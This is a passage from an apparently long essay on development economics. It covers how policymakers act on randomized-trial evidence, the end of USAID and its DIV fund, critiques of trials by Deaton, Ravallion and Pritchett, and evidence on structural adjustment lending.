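Most of the officials then moved their guesses towards the result, though about a quarter did not change theirs. But the officials paid with lottery tickets, not their towns' money, and the researchers asked for the new guesses within minutes.

The second experiment measured actual policy. In late 2016 the researchers invited 881 mayors at a convention, chosen at random from 1,818, to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Several trials had found that such letters work. Of the invited mayors, 37.9% came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the towns in the control group were using reminder letters. Attending the session raised the likelihood that a town used them by 10 percentage points, so averaged across all the invited mayors' towns, the increase was only about 4 points (0.379 × 10).

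Research can change policy, at least when the policy is cheap, simple and brings in money. But Hjort and colleagues could not rule out that a recommendation from the same people, without evidence, would have worked as well.

### Good news and bad news

Officials may also misread evidence. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) questioned 400 people, mostly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid-agency staff. The policymakers expected programmes to have larger effects than the researchers did, and they were more certain even though they knew less about the programmes.

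Vivalt and Coville then showed people invented study results and measured how far their estimates moved:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study's result − old estimate)

The weight *k* that a person gives to a new result is normally between 0 and 1. By the rules of probability, it should be larger when the study is more precise or the person was less certain beforehand. It should not depend on whether the result is welcome, but people gave more weight to results that were better than they had expected. Suppose an official expects a gain of 3 points and uses a *k* of 0.5 for good news and 0.3 for bad. A result of 5 raises her estimate to 4, while a result of 1 lowers it only to 2.4. If she reads many studies whose results are evenly spread around 3, she will end up too optimistic.

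People also seemed to pay too little attention to precision, though the evidence for this was weaker. Vivalt and Coville calculated that after seeing six studies of a cash-transfer programme, a typical respondent would expect the programme to raise school enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while the correct estimate would be 4.1. The researchers in the sample were not clearly less biased than the officials.

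An overestimate of 9% would rarely change a decision. When respondents divided real money between two programmes and further research, they did take precision into account. Those who saw less precise results for cash transfers gave that programme 8.4 percentage points less and research 5.7 points more. Hjort and colleagues found little sign of a bias towards good news among the Brazilian officials, though their test was not very precise. The two studies disagree on that bias, but people in both changed their minds when they saw evidence, so something else must explain why so many good results go unused.

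### Why cities dropped letters that worked

In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), DellaVigna, Kim and Linos followed up 73 trials that 30 US cities had run with a "nudge unit", a team that uses behavioural science to improve government letters and emails. In one trial, a city sent some drivers with unpaid traffic fines a simpler letter than usual. On average, the new messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from a base of about 15%.

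Conditions for using the results were close to ideal, because the messages cost little, the evidence came from the city itself, and city staff had helped design and approve each message. Starting in 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues contacted every department and found that cities had kept using a tested message after only 27% of the trials.

| Trials | Share after which the city used the tested message |
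|---|---|
| Estimated effect was negative | 25% |
| Estimated effect was positive but not statistically significant | 25% |
| Estimated effect was positive and statistically significant | 30% |
| City already sent a similar message (21 trials) | 67% |
| City sent the message for the first time in the trial (52 trials) | 12% |

Cities used the messages with the largest effects somewhat more often, but that difference could be due to chance. The difference in use between old and new messages was 55 percentage points, which is far too large to be due to chance. Academics and nudge-unit staff had predicted 11 points.

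DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to inertia. A department that already sends a letter only has to change the wording, while a new letter needs somebody to take it on as a regular task. When cities failed to adopt a new message, they generally sent nothing. The cost of paper and postage can't explain the gap, since the gap was similar for online messages. It also appeared between departments of the same city, so differences in how well cities are run can't fully explain it. City employees said it would help most if their leaders made adoption a priority, and they rated stronger evidence among the least helpful changes.

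If the cities had adopted every message that worked, the outcomes they targeted would have improved by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The actual improvement was about 0.9 points, so the cities missed about two-thirds of the possible gain.

### Counting the people reached

J-PAL gives much larger figures for its influence. Its *By the Numbers* reports that researchers in its network have conducted more than 2,500 evaluations, and that programmes and policies "informed by" these evaluations have reached 850 million people. Scaling Community of Practice's *Update on J-PAL’s New Evidence to Policy Initiative* includes an earlier J-PAL count of over 400 million. That count covered only programmes that governments or charities had expanded after an evaluation, so the two figures may not be comparable.

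A few huge programmes probably make up much of the total. J-PAL's *Adapting and scaling a program* lists school deworming, which reached over 280 million children in 2019. That number measures activity, like the old records of projects launched and money spent, and would be the same whether or not deworming raises adult earnings. To estimate the benefit, J-PAL would also need to know the effect per person at full scale and what governments would have done without the research.

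The Brazilian experiment shows how much the second point matters. Of every 100 towns whose mayors attended the session, about 42 later used reminder letters. A count of policies "informed by" research could include all 42, but about 32 of those towns would have used the letters anyway.

Counts of people reached also leave out the benefit of ending programs. J-PAL's *Reflecting on the end of USAID* reports that the Indian state of Karnataka saved millions of dollars by ending a fingerprint system for monitoring health workers' attendance after a trial. The evidence alone did not determine that decision, because the results were mixed. The system had not improved doctors' attendance, but babies' birth weights had risen considerably.

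The sister organization Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA, 2026) acknowledges that only a small fraction of programmes with strong evidence have had an impact at scale. One that did is a scheme in Rwanda whose contracts reward teachers partly for what their pupils learn. IPA's *2025 Annual Report* describes how, after a first trial, IPA and its partners tested several versions with the education ministry in 345 schools. In the best version, children learned the equivalent of an extra 0.6 years of material. The ministry then extended the contracts to 3,548 schools in 2025–26. By then it knew how they worked under its own management, which Kenya's government had not known about its contract teachers.

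### The end of USAID

In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had delivered American aid for about sixty years. *The USAID awards the Trump administration killed — and kept* (Miolene, Jerving and Saldinger, 2025) reported on a list the administration gave Congress that March, which showed 5,341 terminated awards and 898 still active. The terminated awards included funding for Gavi, which buys vaccines for millions of children, while an award to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, survived. Strength of evidence can hardly explain that choice, since few kinds of aid have more evidence behind them than vaccination.

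USAID also had a small unit, Development Innovation Ventures (DIV), that paid for evidence. It gave small grants for pilots and larger ones for ideas that had tested well. Devex's *New fund revives USAID’s ‘discovery engine’ outside of government* credits it with supporting more than 300 innovations in 54 countries since 2010. Michael Kremer, who helped lead it, estimated that its early grants had produced at least $17 of social benefit per dollar, mostly because others expanded a few of the projects. The Center for Global Development notes that it had support from both parties. Even so, a notice in USAID's *DIV Annual APS* closed its call for proposals on 27 January 2025, nine months early, and the shutdown put more than 100 active awards at risk.

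In Mexico, by contrast, good results probably helped PROGRESA survive a change of government. But Vicente Fox's team wanted an anti-poverty programme and needed to know whether this one worked. In Washington, the dispute was over whether to have an aid agency at all. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called USAID corrupt, costly and ineffective, and said aid had made governments permanently dependent on the United States. DIV's record was relevant to the charge of ineffectiveness but could not settle the others.

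Todd Moss, co-author of the paper on the 0.7% aid target, argues in *More evidence won’t save development* that Republicans in Congress would not have saved USAID even if they had had a thousand more studies showing that aid works. He is responding to aid supporters who hope that more randomized trials would persuade politicians to defend a new agency. He credits trials with making the aid industry pay attention to cost-effectiveness, but thinks they cannot address economic growth, which matters most to many governments. To rebuild support, he would ask aid's former champions in Congress why they did not fight for it.

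Moss can't know what Congress would have done with more studies, but what happened to DIV supports his view. The evidence still persuaded donors who already cared about cost-effectiveness. In February 2026, DIV reopened as an independent non-profit with $48 million from two private donors (Fortune, 2026). One of them, Coefficient Giving, had already supported DIV when it was part of USAID. The new fund plans to give out $25 million a year, a little more than half of DIV's old budget.

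### Is evidence worth more when budgets shrink?

Otis Reid of Coefficient Giving argues that as aid falls, spending the rest well becomes even more important. J-PAL's *The Evidence Effect* likewise argues that smaller budgets call for stricter standards in choosing programmes. Whether they are right depends on how many good programmes already lacked funding.

Suppose ten programmes cost $10 million each. Five produce $3 of benefit per dollar and five produce $1. An agency with $100 million can fund all ten, so it gains nothing from knowing which are better. If its budget falls to $50 million, choosing five at random produces $100 million of benefit on average, while choosing the best five produces $150 million, so evidence about which are better can now add $50 million of benefit.

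But aid agencies have never been able to fund every good programme. For an agency that always had many to choose from, evidence that raises the benefit per dollar from $2 to $3 adds $100 million in benefits on a $100 million budget, but only $50 million on a $50 million budget. The trials cost the same either way, so a budget cut makes the evidence worth less in total, even though each wasted dollar does more harm.

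J-PAL's *From Pilot to Policy* gives a better reason to keep paying for trials. Governments spend far more on health, education and social protection than all foreign aid combined, so a result that a ministry in India or Indonesia uses can be worth much more than the aid budget that paid for it. This is compatible with Moss's argument, which is about how to win political support for aid, while J-PAL's is about how to spend money well.

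### Twenty years of trials in American schools

The US Institute of Education Sciences (IES) spent nearly $800 million a year on research and paid for many large randomized trials in schools. When IES too faced severe cuts in early 2025, a professional society urgently asked some of its members for examples of federally funded research that had made a real difference to schools. Tyler and Drew (2026) write in *The most important lesson from 20 years of federally funded educational RCTs* that there were no clear cases of policies the trials had shown to work. When the society went to court, its main examples for schools were regional centres that gave districts advice and data analysis.

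DIV had some large successes. The education researchers had a weaker record, partly because their trials rarely gave clear answers. Tyler and Drew cite a 2019 analysis by Hugues Lortie-Forgues and Matthew Inglis of 141 large trials, some of them British, in which the average gain was 0.06 standard deviations. The average confidence interval was 0.30 wide, so a typical trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 or more. A school district can't use such results to rank hundreds of reading courses. IES ran a website for this purpose, the What Works Clearinghouse, but it rated most programmes as having uncertain effects.

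According to a study description on the IES website, dwelling on the trials without significant effects is simplistic because it obscures how science makes progress. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it doesn't help a school district that has to choose a reading course this year.

Clear answers have not guaranteed action either. From the late 1960s the federal government spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Project Follow Through, which compared 22 ways of teaching disadvantaged young children. Haavik and Chilkoti (2026), in *Why America’s massive educational experiment didn’t transform schools*, report that only one, Direct Instruction, improved results, and that few schools use it today. They blame an influential foundation that set out to discredit the findings after the developers of other programmes complained. But the criticism may have been justified. mathematizing4all's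 *Project Follow Through* (2026) quotes reviewers from the 1970s who found serious design flaws and called the evaluation "replicable, reliable, and invalid".

Officials did act on the evidence about teacher evaluation. According to *Why Does Education Policy so Frequently Disappoint?* (2026), evaluating teachers produced meaningful gains for pupils in Cincinnati, Dallas, Chicago and Washington, but 44 state systems achieved little or nothing, mainly because of how the states implemented them.

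A trial can thus evaluate a programme soundly even when nobody has the job, money or skill to act on the result. Pre-analysis plans usually leave out what officials will do with the result. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that researchers prioritize testing things an organization is likely to adopt if they work. Officials could also decide before a trial who will run the programme afterwards, which budget will pay for it, and what result would make them expand or end it. Such a plan would not have saved USAID, but it might have led cities to keep sending many of the letters that worked.

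## What can trials not reach, according to their critics?

Planning ahead helps officials use a trial's result, but only if the trial answered a question that matters to them. Several prominent economists doubt that trials answer such questions as often as their supporters claim. Few of these critics want to abolish trials. Angus Deaton, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2015, and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright write that they oppose "only magical thinking about them".

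### An average without an explanation

Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, point out that a trial estimates an average effect for the people who took part. These are often just the people who were willing or easy to reach. Even for them, the average doesn't show who gained. In an imaginary trial of a workbook, so large that luck hardly matters, pupils without the workbook are split evenly among scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70, and pupils with it are split evenly among 42, 52, 62 and 72. Every pupil may have gained 2 points, but the data fit just as well if the weakest quarter jumped from 40 to 72 and everyone else lost 8 points.

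A teacher would dismiss the second possibility because she knows how pupils learn, not because of anything in these scores. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by recording pupils' earlier scores, as they did in the Kenyan textbook trial, but they can't account for differences that nobody measured.

An average also doesn't explain why a programme worked. Ravallion describes an experiment in Argentina that gave some people on a public-works scheme a voucher covering part of their wages if a private firm hired them. Voucher holders were more likely to find jobs, but official records showed that very few firms claimed the subsidy. Interviews revealed that workers had been using the voucher as a letter of introduction. A government that knew only the average effect might have set up a large wage subsidy when a letter of introduction would have been enough.

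For this reason Deaton and Cartwright want trials to be combined with theory and other kinds of evidence to discover "not 'what works', but 'why things work'". Many researchers now design trials to do that. *RCTs in Development Economics, Their Critics and Their Evolution* (Ogden, 2020) gives several examples. In one, from Sierra Leone, Anne Karing tested coloured bracelets that showed other people that a child had been vaccinated. If the bracelets had merely drawn parents' attention to vaccination, they should have worked about equally well for every vaccine. But their effect depended on how much the community valued the particular vaccine, which suggests that parents wanted to be seen doing the right thing.

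In *Instruments of development* (2009), Deaton argued that trials of projects were unlikely to improve economists' understanding of development, but he welcomed the recent move towards testing theoretical mechanisms. The objection therefore applies mainly to trials that only compare two averages.

### When a biased study beats a trial

Ravallion's earlier example, in which a biased study came closer to the truth than a trial, relied on mean squared error being the sum of the squared bias and the variance. To see why it is, split a study's error into two parts:

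estimate − truth = (average estimate − truth) + (estimate − average estimate)

An estimate's error is its bias, which would be the same however often researchers repeated the study, plus chance error, which averages zero over many repetitions. Squaring this sum also produces a term equal to twice the bias times the chance error, but that term averages zero too. The average squared error is therefore the squared bias plus the variance.

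A larger sample reduces the variance but not the bias, so the better choice depends on the budget. Suppose pupils' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and following a pupil in a trial costs four times as much as looking one up in existing school records.

| Budget | Pupils per arm in the trial | Trial's mean squared error | Pupils per group in the records study | Variance of the records study | Bias below which the records study is better |
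|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20 | 22.5 | 80 | 5.6 | 4.1 points |
| Medium | 200 | 2.3 | 800 | 0.6 | 1.3 points |
| Large | 2,000 | 0.2 | 8,000 | 0.06 | 0.4 points |

In the Kenyan flip-chart study, the bias was equal to about 3 points on such a test. With a bias that large, the records study would be better only on the smallest budget. But Ravallion's objection applies to more trials than the table suggests, because trials that randomize whole schools are less precise than their size implies.

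The argument also assumes that trials cost more per person. Ravallion had seen no systematic data on this for development research. Comparisons at the World Bank suggested that trials were more expensive, but he calls those comparisons crude.

Researchers who use existing data also have more freedom to make a result look good than those who run trials. Ogden cites a study by Abel Brodeur and colleagues that found fewer signs of p-hacking (trying different analyses until one looks significant) in trials than in papers using two popular non-randomized methods. The econometrician Guido Imbens, replying to Deaton, defended economists' efforts to get the right answer at least for the people they study, arguing that these efforts had made empirical economics more credible.

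A ministry should prefer the cheaper study only if it has reason to think the bias is small. For example, if officials give a grant to every family that scores below an arbitrary cutoff, families just below and just above it should be very similar, so comparing them may involve little bias.

### The questions that trials leave out

Researchers can randomly assign goats to families, but they can hardly assign new exchange-rate policies to countries that way. Ravallion therefore argues that a field that relies on trials will learn about an unrepresentative selection of policies. Among published impact evaluations in developing countries, 93% of those on health used a trial, compared with under a third of those on transport, energy or urban development. At the World Bank, the share of new evaluations that used randomization rose from 19% before 2005 to over 80% in 2007–10, and the Bank's evaluators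 found that the evaluations poorly matched its priorities.

These shares don't show that economists stopped studying roads. Trials are only about a tenth of the papers in development journals, so they can't have replaced most other work. Ogden also cites figures showing that trials made up 13% of the papers by the median member of a leading network of development economists. But trials can influence the field beyond their share of papers. *Rebels in Disguise*, an article on the 2019 Nobel prize, argues that the movement made development economics more exclusive without making it better at fighting poverty.

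Lant Pritchett thinks the randomized-trial movement turned away from the most important question. In *Economic growth, to a non-development economist friend*, he recalls that the dispute in the 1990s was over how much national development, mainly growth, could achieve compared with particular programmes. He sees strong evidence for growth in the Center for Global Development's *An Homage to the Randomistas on the Occasion of the J-PAL 10th Anniversary* (2014). In China, Indonesia and Vietnam, the share of people living on about a dollar a day fell from well over half to under 20% in less than thirty years, without any help from randomized trials.

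He also complains that the movement never tested its central claim that more trials would lead to better policy. The United States had been running large social experiments for 35 years when J-PAL opened, yet J-PAL's supporters did not ask whether those experiments had improved American policy. The later experiment with Brazilian mayors tested a small part of the claim, with some success.

Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead (2020) took up Pritchett's argument on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. They cite a survey of 4,000 people in three Indian states about how people had escaped poverty. Only three named help from a charity, and one named winning the lottery. They also report Pritchett's estimate that differences in anti-poverty programmes explain at most 1.2% of the variation in countries' poverty rates after accounting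 for median income.

Those figures describe what has reduced poverty so far, which may differ from what an additional dollar could achieve. Graduation programmes have reached too few people to explain much about national poverty rates. Similarly, a new vaccine that few children receive can't explain differences in child mortality between countries, but it may still be the best thing a donor can buy.

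### Is growth research worth more than tested programmes?

Hillebrandt and Halstead tried to compare the value of the next dollar, using an example from Pritchett. After India's growth sped up in the 1990s and again in 2002, the country produced about $3.6 trillion more than it would have on its earlier path. An Indian economic think tank, known as ICRIER, may have helped to bring about the policies responsible, and the Ford Foundation helped to fund it. Pritchett supposes that the foundation gave $36 million:

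expected benefit = chance that the gift created an effective think tank × chance that the think tank brought about the growth × $3.6 trillion

| Case | Gift created the think tank | Think tank brought about the growth | Expected benefit | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 50% | 10% | $180 billion | $5,000 |
| Pessimistic | 10% | 1% | $3.6 billion | $100 |

In their model, a graduation programme returns about $1.70 per dollar, so the gift is nearly 3,000 times as cost-effective in the optimistic case. They then used the pessimistic chances, replaced India's growth with a more typical episode, and compared the gift with a malaria charity that they rated about three times as cost-effective as a graduation programme. With these changes, the gift and the charity came out roughly equal.

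The model's answer depends almost entirely on probabilities that nobody has measured. If the growth is worth $3.6 trillion, a $36 million gift needs a 1 in 59,000 chance of causing it to match the graduation programme's return per dollar. Pritchett's optimistic case implies a chance of 1 in 20, and his pessimistic case 1 in 1,000. No available evidence can distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

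The example also has a kind of selection bias, because Pritchett picked a think tank in a country that boomed. A fair estimate would include gifts to think tanks in countries that stagnated and to think tanks whose advice did harm. Hillebrandt and Halstead accept that economists contributed to some of the slumps since 1945. They reply that advice can do harm only if governments listen to it, so research that prevents one large mistake could be extremely valuable. This is fair, but the harm still has to be subtracted from the expected benefit, and even the "pessimistic" case does not include it.

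Some supporters of trials doubt that economists know how to produce growth. Chris Blattman, who has run many trials, says that the case for growth advice rests "partly on faith". Pritchett answers that the governments of China, India, Indonesia and Vietnam used economists' evidence to change their policies in pursuit of faster growth, and achieved it. Venezuela ignored economists' warnings and its economy collapsed. He concedes that recommended policies seemed not to work in Latin America during its "lost decades". His examples make it hard to believe that economic advice is worthless, but they don't show how often it works.

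Promoting pro-growth policies would also be political. A Brazilian reader living in Chile warned Hillebrandt and Halstead that voters in many poor democracies reject such policies, and that foreigners who promote them will look like exploiters. Another reader doubted that outsiders know what is good for voters better than the voters do.

Hillebrandt and Halstead proposed about four person-years of research instead of recommending a particular organization to fund. They expected the research to find something much better than the best trial-tested charities. Effective altruists were then giving such charities more than $150 million a year, so the research would cost little by comparison and could be worthwhile even if success was unlikely.

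### Effects on prices, wages and politics

A trial can also mislead because it is small. Suppose a city has 10,000 job seekers and a fixed number of vacancies. A training course for 100 of them helps 20 get jobs they would not otherwise have got. Those jobs would have gone to 20 of the other 9,900 people, so a control group of 100 loses only about 0.2 jobs on average. The trial shows a large benefit, although total employment in the city is the same. Training all 10,000 would not change it either.

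A *general-equilibrium effect* works through prices, wages or politics, so it also reaches people outside the programme. Daron Acemoglu argued in *Theory, General Equilibrium, and Political Economy in Development Economics* (2010) that such effects can shrink or reverse the results of a small study. Political opposition can do the same, because groups that would ignore a pilot may fight a national reform, as the Kenyan teachers' union did over contract teachers.

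Researchers can measure some of these effects by randomizing whole areas. In *Experimentation at Scale* (2017), Karthik Muralidharan and Paul Niehaus urged economists to run trials with representative samples, programmes that already operate at scale, and areas large enough to contain most of the effects on other people. With Sandip Sukhtankar, they had studied a new system that used fingerprint-checking cards to pay people on India's rural public-works programme. The government of Andhra Pradesh introduced the cards in a random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people in total.

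The better-run programme raised poor households' earnings by 14%, but 86% of the increase came from work outside the programme. Private employers had to pay more, apparently because workers now had a better alternative. A small trial that gave the cards to a few workers in each village could not have detected this effect, because employers would have had no reason to raise wages.

Dennis Egger and colleagues carried out a similar test with cash in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022). A charity gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would get the money, and also whether a third or two-thirds of the villages in each wider area would get it. They then compared villages without transfers in the two kinds of area to see how money given to neighbours affected people who received none.

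The transfers amounted to more than 15% of the local economy's yearly output. Households that got nothing also became better off, because recipients spent money at local businesses, while prices hardly rose. Egger and colleagues estimated a local multiplier of 2.5, meaning that each dollar given raised local output by $2.50, although the estimate was not very precise. If people spent 71 cents of each extra dollar on local goods and services, for example, the sellers would earn 71 cents and spend 51 of them locally, the next sellers would spend 36, and so on, for a total of about $2.50.

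Rosenstein-Rodan's shoe-factory example relied on a similar process, and the Kenyan trial is much better evidence for it than the graduation trials. But the Kenyan trial doesn't show that the extra spending would start lasting industrial growth. The multiplier might also be smaller for a national programme, because the trial's money came from abroad, whereas a government that taxed other Kenyans to pay for the transfers would reduce their spending.

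Even a very large trial compares areas within one country, so it cannot measure anything that affects all of them equally, such as a change in the exchange rate or in who governs the country. Acemoglu's objection therefore still holds for national prices and politics, though researchers have shown they can measure local effects on wages and spending.

### Did the critics win?

In 2018 Pritchett began giving a talk called "The Debate is Over. I won. They lost." Ogden, who chaired the board of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that relies heavily on trials, partly agrees. He argues that researchers accepted many of the criticisms without saying so and changed how they worked by registering their plans, testing mechanisms and running larger trials. J-PAL also began having graduate students try to reproduce complete papers from scratch.

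Supporters of trials seldom answered their critics directly. In *Randomized Control Trials in the Field of Development*, Bédécarrats, Guérin and Roubaud (2020) thank Britta Augsburg for debating the substance when other proponents had declined. Ogden thinks the silence is understandable, because a critic needs only a few bad examples, while anyone defending trials in general has to answer for every careless statement by another supporter.

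Ogden explains how the movement changed using a theory that Pritchett helped to develop. According to this theory, organizations improve by working on problems they recognize themselves, in small steps with quick feedback, and seldom by adopting outside experts' solutions. In his account, researchers needed to publish convincing papers, so they worked on the weaknesses that got in the way. Ogden admits that he can't tell whether the critics caused these changes, and that he did not choose his examples systematically. In a later essay, *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited*, Deaton also says that the two sides have learned from each other, "at least to an extent".

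Ogden sees little progress on ethics. Medical researchers are supposed to run a trial only if experts are uncertain whether the treatment helps, a condition called equipoise. Development economists rarely apply it, and Ravallion cites a funder that preferred to pay for trials of programmes with "highly-promising prior evidence". If a programme almost certainly works, it is hard to justify withholding it from a control group. But a strict rule also has a drawback, since it might have ruled out the Kenyan textbook trial.

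Two of the other objections remain despite the changes in practice. No general rule can rank every trial above every non-randomized study, because variance matters as well as bias. Trials also still can't evaluate policies that a whole country adopts at once. Ogden replies that the typical development economist has practically no influence on exchange rates or public debt, and can do more good by improving how a programme runs. That may be good career advice, but a finance minister still has to set policy on exchange rates and debt, and needs evidence about it.

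## Did structural adjustment fail, and why did the verdict change?

In the 1980s and 1990s, the World Bank and the IMF gave finance ministers plenty of advice on exchange rates and debt, which they attached to their adjustment loans. Nobody could randomize the loans or the attached reforms. By the early 2000s, most economists who wrote about the reforms thought they had failed. Since about 2019, several studies have concluded that the reforms had worked, but slowly.

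The two verdicts are partly about different things. People who argue about structural adjustment often merge three claims: that governments carried out the reforms, that they did so because of the loans, and that the reforms raised growth. A rough equation keeps them apart:

effect of loans on growth = extra reform caused by loans × effect of reform on growth + effect of the money itself

Suppose reform raises growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, but the loans cause reform in only one borrower in ten, because the rest would have reformed anyway or never reform. Ignoring any direct effect of the money, the loans then raise the average borrower's growth by 0.15 points, which is too little for any study to detect. Economists who studied the loans would correctly report failure, while those who studied the reforms would correctly report success.

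### Thirty loans to Argentina

Robert McNamara had expected the World Bank to support each borrower for three to five years. Between 1980 and 1999 Argentina got 30 adjustment loans from the Bank and the IMF, and Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana got 26 each. Easterly found that countries that had already received many loans were no less likely to get another than countries that had received few. By 2001 half of the IMF's outstanding loans were to countries that had spent at least seven years out of ten under its programmes.

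The table gives averages from each country's first adjustment loan to 1999.

| Country | Adjustment loans, 1980–99 | Growth per person (% a year) | External deficit (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 30 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 26 | −1.4 | 6.7 |
| Ghana | 26 | 1.2 | 4.2 |
| Pakistan | 20 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Uganda | 20 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| Zambia | 18 | −2.1 | 12.3 |
| Average of the 20 heaviest borrowers | 19 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
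| Average of all developing countries | 7 | 0.3 | 6.0 |

None of the 20 heaviest borrowers reached the 3.3% growth the Bank had projected for developing countries as a whole, and none combined respectable growth with sound policy throughout. Pakistan grew fastest but ended the period with a public debt crisis.

Selection bias could explain a bad result after one loan, but it is a less convincing explanation after 26. Easterly compares borrowing countries to hospital patients, and these patients kept being readmitted. Perhaps adjustment lending didn't work. Perhaps it takes many loans to work, in which case a country should improve a little with each one. Or perhaps the governments never carried out the reforms, in which case someone should ask why the lenders kept lending.

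Easterly tested whether repeated adjustment loans improved countries' policies. He counted a country's policies as severely distorted if it had inflation above 40%, a black-market exchange rate more than 40% away from the official one, a currency overvalued by more than 40%, or interest rates more than 5 percentage points below inflation. About half the borrowers had at least one of these problems, regardless of how many loans they had received. Policies improved across the developing world between 1980 and 1999, but countries with ten loans improved no more than countries with few or none.

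The regressions show the same pattern. Each additional loan was associated with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the chance of a severe distortion, but the association disappeared once Easterly allowed for the general improvement over time. The Bank's advice may also have reached countries that borrowed little, which would hide some of its influence, but that would be a success of the advice rather than the lending.

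These comparisons can't settle what would have happened without the loans, but a defender of the loans has to believe that growth would have been even lower. In 1992 the World Bank estimated that adjustment lending had raised growth in middle-income countries by four percentage points a year. Mexico grew by 0.4% a year over its 20 loans, so if the estimate held there, its economy would have shrunk by 3.6% a year without them. Fifteen years of that would have cut Mexican incomes by more than 40%. Falling export prices don't make the estimate more plausible, because the heaviest borrowers' export prices fell no faster on average than those of other developing countries.

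To get closer to causation, Easterly looked for loans that countries received for political reasons. Mobutu's Zaire got nine adjustment loans despite terrible policies, and friends of the big donors generally had easier access. If a country's voting record at the United Nations or its colonial past affects its growth only through the number of loans it gets, economists can use these politically driven differences in lending to estimate how loans affect growth. The estimated effect was positive but tiny, and not distinguishable from zero. Political ties and the other variables he used explained only about a quarter of the differences in lending, so this test could easily have missed a moderate effect. His 2002 draft had found that repeated lending slightly improved some policies, but the published version found no such improvement, and neither version detected an effect on growth.

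Other studies of adjustment lending found positive, negative and zero effects on growth, so the case against the loans rests more on countries' repeated borrowing than on any one regression. Of 18 low-income countries that borrowed heavily, 17 later became eligible for debt relief, compared with 8 of the 17 that borrowed less. Later work on aid in general is consistent with this. *Does Aid Cause Changes in Economic Freedom?* compares similar countries that got different amounts of aid and finds that overall aid had no meaningful effect on how market-oriented their policies became.

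### How the reforms came to share the blame

Easterly noted in the 2002 draft that adjustment loans and adjustment policies are very different, a distinction most of the debate ignored. Latin America and Africa had borrowed, reformed to some degree and stagnated, so many economists concluded that the reforms didn't work.

In 1995, six years after Williamson wrote his list, the economist Paul Krugman called the results in reforming countries distinctly disappointing, and the World Bank's own chief economist for Latin America saw little progress against poverty there. A Bank review in 2005 observed that some countries had grown fast with modest reforms while others had reformed widely without growing. In 2006 Dani Rodrik of Harvard wrote that nobody really believed in the Washington Consensus any more. Easterly collected these statements in 2019, along with two of his own.

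Supporters of the reforms had two replies, according to *The Baker Hypothesis* (Chari, Henry and Reyes 2021). Some said that governments had found the reforms difficult and had not tried them. If few governments had really reformed, the stagnation of the 1980s and 1990s was poor evidence about the effects of reform. Others said that the results were positive but modest.

### What changed between 1998 and 2015

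Easterly's 2019 paper somewhat strengthens the supporters' case. He returned to the question with 17 more years of data and measured how common bad policy had been. He called inflation above 40% extreme and inflation between 20% and 40% moderately bad, and set similar bands for the black-market exchange rate, overvaluation, interest rates and trade.

The critics gave their verdict when many of the reforms had barely started. The share of countries with inflation above 20% peaked at about 40% in 1995, the year of Krugman's verdict, and fell to about 5% by 2015. Up to the early 1990s, more than a third of countries had at least one extreme policy problem, but such problems almost disappeared in the new century.

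Growth recovered too. Easterly estimated how much more slowly countries grew in years of bad policy, then calculated how much growth should have changed as policy improved. He did this with an old database that ends in the 1990s and again with the new one.

| Region and period | Actual change in growth (points a year) | Change that policy improvements would account for |
|---|---|---|
| Africa, 1980–88 to 1989–98, old data | 0.7 | 0.0 |
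| Latin America, 1980–88 to 1989–98, old data | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Africa, 1980–98 to 1999–2015, new data | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Latin America, 1980–98 to 1999–2015, new data | 1.7 | 1.7 |

An economist writing in 1998 had good reason to be disappointed, since policy had not improved much and the improvements seemed to bring little growth. But the match in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because Easterly estimated the link between policy and growth from data that include the recovery, so he was explaining it after the fact.

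He makes no claim about causation. Bad policy may slow growth, but an economic collapse can also push a government into printing money, which causes inflation. He compared growth with policy in the same year, which can't separate the two explanations. Controlling for civil wars and export prices made little difference to the results for extreme policies. In countries that had at least one extreme policy in 1980–98, growth rose from 0.7% to 2.1% a year, while in the others it fell from 2.3% to 1.7%. Some of the rise would probably have happened anyway, because countries in an unusually deep crisis tend to recover somewhat whatever they do.

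The revision also does not fully vindicate Williamson's ten points. The strong results concern extremely bad policies, which few critics would defend. For moderately bad policies, the link with growth was mostly fragile, as in Easterly's earlier regressions. Easterly had no good data on privatization or deregulation, two of the most disputed reforms.

### Reformers and non-reformers in Africa

In *Washington Consensus Reforms and Economic Performance in Sub-Saharan Africa*, Archibong, Coulibaly and Okonjo-Iweala (2020) did include privatization. They counted a country as a market reformer if it made at least six privatization deals between 1988 and 1999, and compared growth per person before and after 2000.

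| Countries | Average growth, 1980–99 (% a year) | Average growth, 2000–19 (% a year) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market reformers | about −0.6 | 1.5 | +2.1 |
| Others | about 0.2 | 1.6 | +1.4 |

Supporters of reform had predicted that reformers would do better than before and better than countries that did not reform. After 2000 the privatizers did much better than before, but they only caught up with the others. The same was true of countries with smaller budget deficits. Countries that had opened to trade ended up growing somewhat faster than the others, at 1.9%, but they had improved by about the same amount.

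Commodity prices also boomed after 2000, but African countries that didn't depend on commodities improved more than those that did. Creditors cancelled a great deal of African debt in the same period. Growth rose by 2.3 points in countries that got this relief and by only 0.3 points in the rest. But creditors often required market reforms in exchange, so a simple comparison can't separate the effect of the relief from that of the reforms. Archibong and colleagues say they have not established causes.

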